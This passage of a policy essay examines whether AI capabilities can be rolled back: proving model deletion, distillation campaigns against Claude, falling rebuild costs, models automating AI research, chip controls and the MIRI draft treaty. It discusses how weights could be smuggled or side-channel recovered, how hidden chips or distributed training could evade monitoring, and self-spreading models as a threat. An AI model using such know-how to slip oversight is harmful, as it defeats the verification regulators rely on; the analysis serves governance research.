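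During training, a developer usually runs many copies of the model's weights at once on different chips. It also regularly saves the model's state as a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not waste weeks of work. By the end there may be a great many checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as capable as the finished model. More copies then go to the data centres that serve customers. A developer that wanted to cheat could keep one of these copies and delete the rest.

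A developer that has deleted every copy of a model can't prove that none remain. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, inspectors could check its uranium accounts, but copying a model uses up nothing that they could count.

Doubt about whether a model has been fully deleted would be smaller if one trusted custodian had held the weights from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests several ways for governments to check one another's AI work, some of which would also help with deletion. A data centre could keep a register of everything its chips do, and a verifier could rerun some of the recorded work to check the register's accuracy. Inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Operators could also keep the weights inside a single data centre with strong security, which inspectors would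 watch closely.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips, to stop the group from joining a larger training run. This would also make it harder to smuggle out weights, which are far larger than text answers. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days. If the register matched the traffic records, destroying the storage inside would be fairly convincing evidence that the model was gone.

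Barnett thinks that even tamper-proof logs would not settle the matter. Someone could in principle work out the weights from a chip's physical signals, such as changes in its power consumption, and this would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider. However, researchers have mainly demonstrated such attacks on small networks, so for a model with a trillion weights, an employee with an ordinary copy is probably a bigger risk.

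A more serious objection is that the records must begin before training does. Inspectors who arrived later could guard the copies they found but would not know whether others had already been moved elsewhere. Barnett would therefore keep monitoring a developer's chips even after the developer said it had deleted a dangerous model, but concedes that this may not be enough. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to need years of development, though they think physical inspection could often be used instead.

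How much doubt about a deletion is tolerable depends on who has to be convinced. A national regulator can question employees, seize computers and prosecute people who lie. Foreign inspectors would have only the powers the developer's government gave them, and would have to consider that this government might have kept a copy itself.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even reliable proof that a model had been deleted would not cover what other developers had learned from its answers. They need only accounts with the service to distill a hosted model, because they can train their own models on its saved answers without needing its weights.

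A small set of worked answers can improve a model that already has the underlying knowledge. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to produce worked answers to 1,000 hard questions. They then trained an open model with 32 billion weights on these answers, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and made it reason for longer before answering. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics. The open model must already have known most of the mathematics, so the answers probably taught it how to use what it knew.

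Commercial distillation can be far larger. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The AI research newsletter Interconnects quotes these totals in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

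Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from data attached to the requests and from the computers that sent them, and that the timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of its competitors against the original logs.

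The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copying helped. A company that distils still needs a good base model, chips and skilled engineers, and the three accused companies had all of these. Distillation probably helps them more by saving time on particular skills, such as programming, than by giving them abilities they could never have developed themselves.

Competitors can still defeat a withdrawal if they copy the model by collecting its answers while it is public. Fable 5 was public for three days before Anthropic suspended it, and MiniMax had needed only one day to start collecting answers from a new model. Nobody has reported that a rival copied Fable 5 in those three days, but any that did would have kept the answers. Withdrawing a model stops competitors from collecting more, so it may slow them a little.

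Anthropic has since said that it cut the rate of distillation by more than 90 per cent. It can measure only the attempts it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, so competitors could not collect its answers. But OpenAI could still use the model's answers to train other models, as DeepSeek did when it made smaller models from R1. The FTC dealt with a similar problem by ordering companies to delete everything they had built with data they were not allowed to use. To remove an AI capability completely, a government would have to order the deletion of every model trained on the original's answers, including models in other countries whose developers never admitted using those answers.

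## Rebuilding an AI model from published methods and staff knowledge

Even if a government deleted a model completely, including every checkpoint and every other model trained on its answers, the developer could still train a replacement, as Paravision had done with its face recognition model before the FTC's order took effect. Replacing a large language model would take much more work, and how long it took would depend on which inputs survived the deletion.

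### What a rebuilder needs

| Input | What it includes | How much outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The design of the network, the stages of training and the settings for each | Detailed reports from developers of open models; much less from the leading American companies |
| Data | Trillions of words of text, plus worked answers and practice tasks for the later stages | Large cleaned collections of web text, but little of what companies pay experts to write |
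| Code | Software that splits training across many chips and saves checkpoints | Good general-purpose versions, but not the leading companies' own |
| Chips | Thousands, for a leading model | Cloud companies rent them out |
| Experienced staff | People who have trained large models before | Only by hiring them |

Methods, data and code are explicit knowledge, although companies keep some of it secret. These secrets can leak more easily than skills can spread, because an employee who changes jobs can describe a training recipe in an afternoon.

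Data is probably the hardest of these three to replace. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that better data explains much of the recent improvement in models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, one of their suppliers, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. If the data had been deleted too, as the FTC's orders required, a rebuilder could re-collect web text but would have to pay the experts again.

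The rebuilder would also know that the model had worked and roughly how much computing it took. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment thought the same kind of knowledge was their main advantage over the inventors of the bomb.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It is very weak by current standards, but people have re-created it many times and published what it cost.

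OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week. This cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time, according to Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI first released only smaller versions because it feared misuse of the full one. About six months later, in August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, announced that they had built their own copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They had to collect the training text themselves because OpenAI had not published its own. OpenAI released the full model that November.

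Reproducing GPT-2 has become far cheaper since then. Morales's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes Karpathy's 2024 reproduction. The later figures come from *nanochat*, Karpathy's public training code, whose users compete to reach GPT-2's level fastest.

| Date | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
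| 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 2 hours | $48 |

The 2026 models match GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests, which is presumably what a rebuilder would care about, though none of these runs recreates OpenAI's original GPT-2 weights.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, a researcher on AI progress, divides the saving between 2019 and 2024 into three factors. Computing on rented chips became about ten times cheaper. Karpathy also needed about a third as many operations, because he used better text and did not train on the same text repeatedly, which OpenAI probably did. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two mostly to software that keeps the chips busier.

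*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, covers the whole period to January 2026, in which the cost fell about 600-fold. Byrnes roughly splits this into factors of 6 for cheaper chips, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware and 8 for better data. His saving from chips is smaller than Gundlach's, even over a longer period, because he uses a general trend of 30 per cent a year, whereas Gundlach compares the rental prices and peak speeds of the two chips that OpenAI and Karpathy used. Both splits are uncertain, as Gundlach warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four and Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert.

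Most of the saving would survive even if chips went back to their 2019 prices. On either estimate of the chip saving, the January 2026 recipe would then cost between $400 and $800. The rest of the gain comes from public code and text. The fastest run on the March 2026 leaderboard set its record by switching to a different public text collection, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, fixes the training text and the model's approximate size. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the contest's 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and inventions made during the contest 1.6 times. Each record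 comes with its code, so a newcomer can build on all the earlier ones.

One of those records came from an AI system called Station, which found that the training code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. The impurity in Fogbank surprised Los Alamos in a similar way, but this bug was in a public file where anyone could look for it.

GPT-2 is tiny, however. Training Karpathy's version takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, or 100,000 times as much. If DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had cost $3 an hour each, Karpathy's current price, two months of training R1's base model would have cost nearly $9 million. That excludes salaries, data and earlier trial runs,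 but it is far below the cost of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that the DeepSeek model at least matched on most tests. Morales reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

### How fast the cost falls

Algorithmic progress usually means better methods that reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If a deleted model takes less computing to rebuild each year, its reconstitution time shrinks even if nobody is trying to rebuild it. Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary greatly.

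Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text-prediction tests. They found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months (likely range 5 to 14 months), a little under a threefold reduction each year.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rates about 200 models and 40 tests on one scale, much as chess ratings do for players and puzzles. It then uses statistics to separate the gains due to more computing from those due to better software, and estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

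The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. For each level of ability on a combined index, the paper measures how quickly the least computing any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave some levels more weight, based on the researcher's judgement, was about 60-fold.

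| Estimate | What it compares | Less computing each year | What a $300 million run would cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | Small models of fixed size, trained on the same text | 1.6 times | $73 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Text prediction, before later training stages | About 3 times | $11 million |
| Epoch AI, to 2025 | Leading models on about 40 tests | About 6 times | $1.4 million |
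| MIRI, 2023–2025, median | Cheapest models to reach each level | 16 times | $73,000 |
| MIRI, 2023–2025, weighted average | Cheapest models to reach each level | 60 times | $1,400 |

The last column compounds each rate and assumes that chip prices stay the same. Nobody is known to have matched a leading 2023 model for $1,400, so the highest rate probably does not last for years at any one level of capability. The MIRI researcher forecast a lower rate for the following year, 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

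Part of the gap arises because the estimates count different things as progress. Gundlach's figure of 1.6 excludes gains from better data. Including those gains, and gains from using data more wisely, raises it to about 2.2. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures include the later stages, where developers have recently made some of their largest gains.

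The benefit of new methods also depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and his colleagues compared old and new methods. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested together reduced the computation needed only about eightfold compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network. Most of the benefit at larger scales came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Both changes help more as models grow. An estimate such as Ho and colleagues' can therefore show steady progress in years when researchers invented little and simply trained larger transformers.

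Gundlach's team ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more computation, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed at about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this guess counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers work to keep them busy, the gain may already be in the figure for computing.

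The data are also thin. Ho, who led the 2024 study, reports that the error bars of published estimates together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess in 2026 was 10-fold, with a likely range of 2 to 50, though he admitted that his answer might change from day to day.

Someone rebuilding a deleted model would be catching up with a level already reached, which is what the MIRI researcher measured. But companies often catch up by distillation, in which a new model learns from one that is already ahead. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability while using about 3 per cent of the computing. If one company deleted a model and its rivals kept theirs, the rebuilder could learn from the rivals' models, and the higher estimates would be the better guide. If every model at that level were gone, there would be no model to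 distil from, and something nearer threefold seems more realistic.

### What staff know that papers leave out

Training at full scale involves problems that published methods rarely describe. In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips, and published its engineers' log. Over about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. At times the training became unstable, and the engineers had to make smaller adjustments to the weights and restart from an earlier checkpoint, judging when to do this and how far back to go.

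The log turned some of that judgement into explicit knowledge, as the manual did for the gloves in Iran. DeepSeek's report on R1 also has a section on approaches that failed. Documents like these help other teams avoid some expensive mistakes, but the most useful mistakes to learn from are probably those of companies that don't publish.

The pay companies offer is another sign that people matter. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief told employees that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were. Even much smaller offers would show that a company can't get what it wants from papers alone. They don't show that it is paying for tacit skill, because recruits also bring ideas that rivals have kept secret, and hiring them weakens the competitor they leave.

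Barnett adds that fairly few researchers can still meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But returning to a point that others have already reached is easier, and many more people could probably do that.

The best evidence against a large role for unwritten skill is how quickly rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and showed users only summaries of its reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described its own method. Within days, a group at Berkeley said it had spent less than $30 to produce the same kind of behaviour in a small model on a simple number game.

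OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, the case is less impressive, although the answers would not have explained the training method. DeepSeek also already had a strong base model, a large stock of chips and staff who had trained several models. It is therefore comparable to one established nuclear weapons laboratory catching up with another, but it caught up much faster than Livermore produced a successful design. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

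AI engineers can also relearn a lost skill faster than weapons designers, because practice is quick and inexpensive. Los Alamos needed up to five years to take a design from idea to test. Users of Karpathy's code can try an idea on a small model in about five minutes and do a full GPT-2 run in two hours. So the uninvention thesis is much weaker for AI, at least at small scale. The largest training runs take months and cost many millions of dollars, so few people can practise on them. If every company stopped such runs for ten years, that part of the skill might well fade.

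### Models that can do AI research

Skills are lost as people forget, retire and die. Perkovich and Acton expected a disarmed state's advantage to last about as long as its final generation of engineers. A model that can do some of an AI researcher's work would keep part of that skill in its weights, which do not decay, so the skill could outlast the people who had it.

The companies' own figures suggest that this has begun. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

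OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, claims that the company has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

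All of these measures are self-reported, and impressive numbers help AI companies sell their products and attract investors. The share of code a model writes is also a poor measure of how much research it does, because a model can write most of the code while people decide which experiments are worth running.

Independent tests have had more modest results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

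METR's speedrun data suggest something similar. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of the four ideas as deep. Many recent human contributions were no deeper, though, and nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the four successes. In July, a second METR study (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents were better value than people only on budgets of at most about $3,000.

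These tests mostly measure the ability to find something new. Rebuilding a deleted model would mostly involve engineering that people have done before, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study completed that part. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, tests something closer to rebuilding. It gives an agent the training code for one speedrun record, and the agent must reproduce the next, sometimes with detailed hints. The agents of that time struggled even with the hints, but models have improved a great deal since, so the result probably understates what current ones can do.

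Such models currently store a good deal of engineering skill but much less judgement about what to try. That skill would already help a team rebuilding from documents. The Nth Country physicists depended on an intermediary who took their questions to experienced designers. A novice in AI can now put similar questions to a model, which can also write and run the experiment.

The success of a rollback therefore depends partly on which other models remain. Suppose a government deleted its most dangerous models, moved the researchers to other jobs and waited for their skills to fade. The wait would achieve much less if the government kept a model that could do research, or if one were available as open weights. Barnett makes the related point that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the same research. Open models have recently been a year or less behind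 closed ones, so any research skills that closed models have in 2026 could be in models that anyone can download by the end of 2027.

### AI latency

Some analysts want governments to deliberately keep the means to rebuild AI models. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, call this "AI latency" and name Japan as the clearest example of nuclear latency. They think Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese companies, and cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. But if Europe only buys AI from abroad, it will have nothing to fall back on if a foreign government or company cuts off access.

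They want Europe to be able to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. A group of willing countries would:

- set up a permanent laboratory that distils and adapts the best open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does;
- invest in shared data sets and computing within Europe;
- train people in every stage of building a model, so that the knowledge does not sit only with foreign suppliers;
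- practise switching government services from one model to another;
- agree in advance what would count as a crisis, along the lines of NATO's mutual defence clause.

Much of this list is about tacit knowledge. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect the engineers to do useful work in normal times, which should maintain their skills. Test teams at the Nevada test site had no such everyday work, which is partly why American readiness to test declined. Japan's civil reactors are the better parallel, since electricity customers pay for most of the work that maintains the expertise.

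The parallel with Japan is weaker in other respects. Japan could build nuclear weapons but has promised not to, whereas no treaty stops Europe from building a large model. Ward-Jackson and McBride also make a closer comparison, with "surge capacity", the ability to expand arms production in wartime. They claim that latency would deter other countries from cutting Europe off, but they offer no evidence, and researchers disagree even about how much nuclear latency deters.

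Japan also has about 10 tonnes of plutonium on its own soil, whereas Europe buys most of its AI chips from American designers, which have them made mainly in Taiwan. A dispute that cut off American models might cut off new chips as well. The plan also relies on other countries' companies continuing to publish good open models. If they stopped, Europe could keep using the last ones released, but would have to train any better model itself.

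Ward-Jackson and McBride do not estimate how long Europe would need. Switching a ministry to an open model already running on European servers might take days. Training a new general-purpose model would take months if the chips, data and staff were ready, and years if Europe had to assemble them first.

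## Proposals to halt AI by limiting chips, training and research

Europe could train its own general-purpose model within months if it had the chips, data and staff. A government that wanted to stop such training everywhere could do little about data and methods that are already public, but it could try to restrict chips, large training runs and new research. The most detailed plan for restricting all three is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

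### The MIRI agreement

Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all groups above this limit. Companies could keep their large data centres, but owners of smaller groups above the limit might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

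The limits on training depend on how much computing a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

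By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models, including DeepSeek's R1, above the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep running all of them, partly because Scher and colleagues see no way to stop anyone from using weights that are already public. The agreement would therefore stop companies from making new models of this size, but it would not roll AI back.

The limit on the size of unregistered chip clusters is consistent with the limits on training. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to complete a training run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

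Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference. With current methods, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that only run one, so linking chips with slow cables would allow inference but not large-scale training. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the work an operator had declared. If none of this satisfied them, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

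Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that would be dangerous to run, because it is much harder to check what people are doing with a finished model.

### Why research has to be covered

Models would keep improving through better data and algorithms even if a ceiling on computing were set below what developers commonly use today, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

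Suppose reaching a given level of ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the ceiling, and better methods divide this figure by *r* every year. After *t* years it takes 10²⁶/*r*ᵗ FLOP. This falls to the ceiling of 10²⁴ when *r*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln(100)/ln(*r*). The requirement falls to 10²² in twice that time.

| Improvement each year (*r*) | Years until the model fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it fits under 10²² FLOP |
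|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25.3 | 50.5 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The three faster rates come from published estimates of algorithmic progress and assume that research continues unrestricted at a steady pace. The two slower rates are only illustrations, because nobody knows how far a ban would slow research. Even a partly effective ban would matter a lot to supporters of a halt, because slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would make the ceiling last about eleven years instead of four.

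The sixtyfold rate is probably too high for a project trying to go beyond every existing model, since such a project would have no better model to distil from. The ceiling might also slow research by itself, since Gundlach's experiments suggest that the most valuable new methods show their full benefit only in large runs. But Karpathy's users have made many improvements on eight H100s, half the number anyone could own without registering them.

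Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another step like that would use up nearly two of the four years in the threefold case, and inspectors might have little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips and make the ceiling irrelevant.

The draft treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

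- better ways of training general-purpose models;
- ways of spreading a training run over many small sites;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. A technical body would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under supervision.

### Whether anyone could verify a research ban

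Scher and colleagues argue that few people can do AI research at the highest level, which would help governments monitor it even though it needs no large building that a satellite can see. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Under the proposal, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. American and Chinese auditors would work inside some organisations that used to do AI research.

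These measures would have a good chance of exposing a programme with hundreds of staff but, as Scher and colleagues concede, would be much less likely to expose a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. A government that kept inspectors out of its military laboratories could not prove that it had no secret programme there.

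A ban on research would also damage open science, because AI researchers publish much of their work and the draft would forbid them from publishing or teaching anything in the banned categories. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a halt last.

Proponents of limits on AI research cite two American precedents. Since 1946, the law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government also used arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996.

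Cryptography is a closer precedent for restricting AI research than nuclear secrecy, since private companies and universities worked on it and the results were easy to copy. It is a discouraging precedent because the government eventually relaxed its rules on cryptography. Nuclear secrecy has lasted, but it began in government laboratories before anyone had published a working design. AI researchers have already published the basic methods, so a ban could only limit new research.

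### Chips as the point of control

Chips are the one part of an AI capability that nobody can copy as a file or pass on in conversation. Their production depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. A chip factory would also be far harder to set up in secret than a laboratory.

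AI chips also have a life cycle of "typically only a few years", according to Scher and colleagues. Model weights and published papers do not wear out, but the stock of chips would run down if factories stopped replacing them. It might run down more slowly than that figure suggests, because owners often replace chips to get better ones and would have less reason to do so if the treaty stopped companies from designing them.

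The draft treaty has stricter rules for factories than for chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, and the coalition would keep track. Selling the machines that make chips would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could buy the machines, leave the treaty and keep producing chips for years. The two governments could also limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth.

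A harsher version would close the factories and destroy existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would leave others plenty of time to intervene. This version would come closest to dismantling a nuclear industry. They decided against it because it would also end harmless uses of AI, and because they think inspectors could monitor chips well enough.

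Monitoring production does not cover chips already sold, and smugglers have moved some of these without leaving records. Most of their combined computing power is in a small number of large data centres. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find the smaller sites, governments would use sales records, tips from staff and inspections at 24 hours' notice.

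How much hidden chips matter depends on the state of research. At the speed assumed for the 16-chip limit, 1,000 hidden H100s would take more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than two weeks for one of 10²⁴. So a thousand missing chips might be tolerable in the first year of a halt but a serious danger five years later, if better methods had by then cut the computation needed 100-fold.

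### What governments could still reverse

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, lists 15 developments that would make a halt harder or impossible for governments to impose, and rates how easily governments could reverse each. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, help to build a model that could, or be turned into one.

| How easily governments could reverse it | Developments |
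|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI, including models that gain ability by running for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can run and spread by themselves |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
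| Reversible | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips; political influence of AI companies; states refusing international inspection; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

All five developments in the top row involve methods or software, which people can copy. Those in the bottom row mostly depend on political decisions, which a later government could change.

Barnett's ratings are his own judgement, and some are open to question. He puts training spread over many sites in the middle row, although a published method for it would be as hard to withdraw as any other. He may have been thinking of government responses, such as lowering the limit on unregistered chips or asking internet companies to look for suspicious traffic. The failure of research restrictions is a similar case, because a government could tighten a weak ban later but couldn't take back what researchers had discovered in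 the meantime.

Barnett doubts that governments would recognise their last chance to act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He recommends that governments take some fairly cheap steps now, such as recording where chips are, keeping chipmaking machines from spreading to more countries, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

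### How long a pause could hold

A pause might become harder to enforce even if both sides obeyed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. That share falls as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

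During the pause neither country improves its models, but both go on adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that starts to cheat later therefore catches up faster:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up by cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Gan then asks when a country would gain by cheating. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if the other does, since both then race. Cheating therefore brings no gain once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

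Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by not racing. At Gan's baseline price, that pays for enough inspection to discover a secret programme after 18 months on average, with a 32 per cent chance of discovering it within 6.9 months. The agreement can therefore hold until month 18.9, after which the follower would need less than 6.9 months to catch up.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
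|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, which determine the scores. The baseline also assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, whereas Gan's simulation of a race gives 80 per cent. With the simulated risks, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat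 to restart is not credible.

Even where the agreement holds, a follower that cheated would have up to a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. The risk of being caught may still be enough to deter cheating, but a government afraid of superintelligence would probably want a better chance of detecting it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause by America and China, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's baseline figures, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would stop being worthwhile in less than two years.

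Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing during the pause and that a cheat can use it. Under the MIRI agreement, most chips would be in monitored sites, so a secret programme would have to rely on hidden ones. The coalition could also limit chip production to stop total computing power from growing, and in Gan's model the follower's catch-up time would then stop shrinking. The model is therefore better evidence for limiting chip production during a pause than for any particular date.

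### A pause defined by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal borrows the measure that American negotiators used for the 2015 Iran deal. Governments would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Dangerous AI means a system that can improve itself without human help, or one that can help people carry out a biological attack. The aim is to have at least one year to react, and the rest is a margin for error.

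Governments could lengthen this breakout time by restricting which models are in use or how many chips one organisation may hold. For example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing Anthropic's older Fable 5 with twice as many. If someone leaked a better training method or released a powerful model, governments would tighten the limits.

The proposal's author thinks that at the current pace AI is only one to two years from improving itself, so limiting future models would not be enough. Governments would also have to destroy the weights of the strongest existing models, including at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Unlike the MIRI agreement, this would be a real rollback.

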